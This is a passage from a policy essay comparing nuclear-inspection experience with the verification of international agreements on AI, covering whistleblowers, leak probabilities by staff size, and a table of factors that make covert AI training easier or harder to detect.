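Critics of the nuclear analogy, including the defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, object that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. This difference affects detection as well as politics. An undeclared reprocessing plant is suspicious anywhere because few countries have any reason to reprocess plutonium, but nearly every country has reasons to run data centers, so discovering one reveals little until somebody learns what it is being used to compute.

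Like AI, nuclear technology is dual-use. The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material, and the IAEA has worked with that ambiguity for decades. Inspectors can resolve it by measuring enrichment, because uranium at 90% enrichment has almost no civilian use. There is no equivalent measurement for a training run, since the FLOP used is only a rough proxy for danger.

Secrecy is another difference. An inspector can measure uranium enrichment without learning how to design a warhead, but one who examines an AI model may see a company's most valuable property or an intelligence agency's work, so states have more reason to refuse inspection. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study, and much of the hardware they propose is meant to get around it.

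They find that agreements to share AI knowledge or equipment are about as verifiable as similar agreements on other sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy. They think rules on computation pose "fundamentally new challenges," but point out that people already use cryptography to verify digital claims over the internet worldwide.

The nuclear analogy is more useful for designing an AI inspection system than for predicting how often it will succeed. Declarations, short-notice visits and a presumption of guilt when a state refuses entry would help inspectors whatever the technology. Nuclear detection rates are much harder to apply to AI, because they depend on how long the nuclear programs took, how few innocent plants resembled them and how long their traces lasted.

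### People who talk

Covert nuclear and AI programs both need people, and people have exposed secrets that no sensor could detect. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, gave photographs of its plutonium plant to *The Sunday Times* of London. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

The chance that somebody talks rises with the size of the staff. If each of n people has an independent chance q of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is one in 1,000, again for illustration, that chance is 63% for a staff of 1,000, 26% for 300 and 3% for 30. The contributor list for GPT-4 had close to 300 names, and the list for the first Gemini models had close to 1,000. A state that could automate enough of the research to need only 30 people would avoid most of this risk.

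According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, people are the most likely source of leaks from a secret project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people. Most of them did not know what they were building, so the number who could have revealed the secret was much smaller. The project stayed secret from the American public until Hiroshima, but not from the Soviet Union, which had sources at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A program can therefore be hidden from the public while a rival knows a great deal about it.

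A data center's purpose is even easier to hide from its workers. Electricians and cooling engineers do the same work whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a shopping site. Only the researchers and some operators would know the difference, and a whistleblower among them would also need to know that the work was forbidden and have a safe way to report it.

Researchers disagree about how much whistleblowers would help. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues say the effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The nuclear cases contain evidence for both views. An Iraqi engineer who fled to American forces in 1991 explained what inspectors had failed to understand at Tarmiya, but no defector is publicly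 known to have exposed Kangson in the 16 years before its existence became public.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Two would also monitor the employment of AI researchers. Monitoring researchers has a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The same inference would be weaker in AI because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

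Human sources also produce false alarms. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, said Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government used his account in its case for war in 2003, and he later admitted he had made it up. A paid whistleblower program would attract some people like him, so its reports would need checking against other evidence.

AI may make such checking harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap, fill the world with disinformation and perhaps make electronic communications less secure. It concludes that human sources will become more important, but warns that a security service could use AI to predict where a foreign intelligence officer will meet an agent.

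Guards and secrecy rules are poor evidence of a violation. AI Frontiers suggests that an American "AI Manhattan Project" could protect its model weights from theft in heavily secured data centers, modeled on the secure rooms where American defense organizations handle classified material. From outside, such a site would look much like one used to hide a forbidden training run.

### What changes the odds

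The table sorts the main differences between the two kinds of program by their effect on a monitor's chance of catching covert AI work.

| Effect on catching AI | Feature | Covert nuclear program | Covert AI program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | Power | 0.2 MW for 1,000 P-2 centrifuges | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100s |
| Easier | Source of key equipment | Many states may be able to build simple centrifuges | A few companies make nearly all frontier chips |
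| Easier | Growth after supplies stop | A plant with uranium can keep making HEU | A data center cannot make more chips |
| Easier | Use at large scale | A stored bomb needs no power | Thousands of copies of a model need thousands of chips |
| Harder | Time needed | Usually several years | Possibly months, if the chips and building are ready |
| Harder | Innocent look-alikes | Few lawful enrichment or reprocessing plants | Thousands of lawful data centers |
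| Harder | Smallest useful size | Changes little, because physics sets the amount of material | Shrinks as algorithms and chips improve |
| Harder | Traces afterwards | Uranium particles last for years | Almost none without records made at the time |
| Harder | Copies of the product | Each bomb needs more fissile material | Copying a file is enough |
| Depends on inspection rights | Purpose of a known site | Swipe samples can reveal HEU | Meters, taps and re-run samples could reveal forbidden training |
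| Depends on inspection rights | Checking stocks | Inspectors weigh material, with some error | Inspectors could count chips exactly, given a register |
| Depends on inspection rights | Clearing false alarms | The Additional Protocol allows visits to undeclared sites | No treaty gives inspectors entry |
| Depends on inspection rights | Interviews with staff | Possible where the state cooperates | Possible only if a future agreement provides for them |
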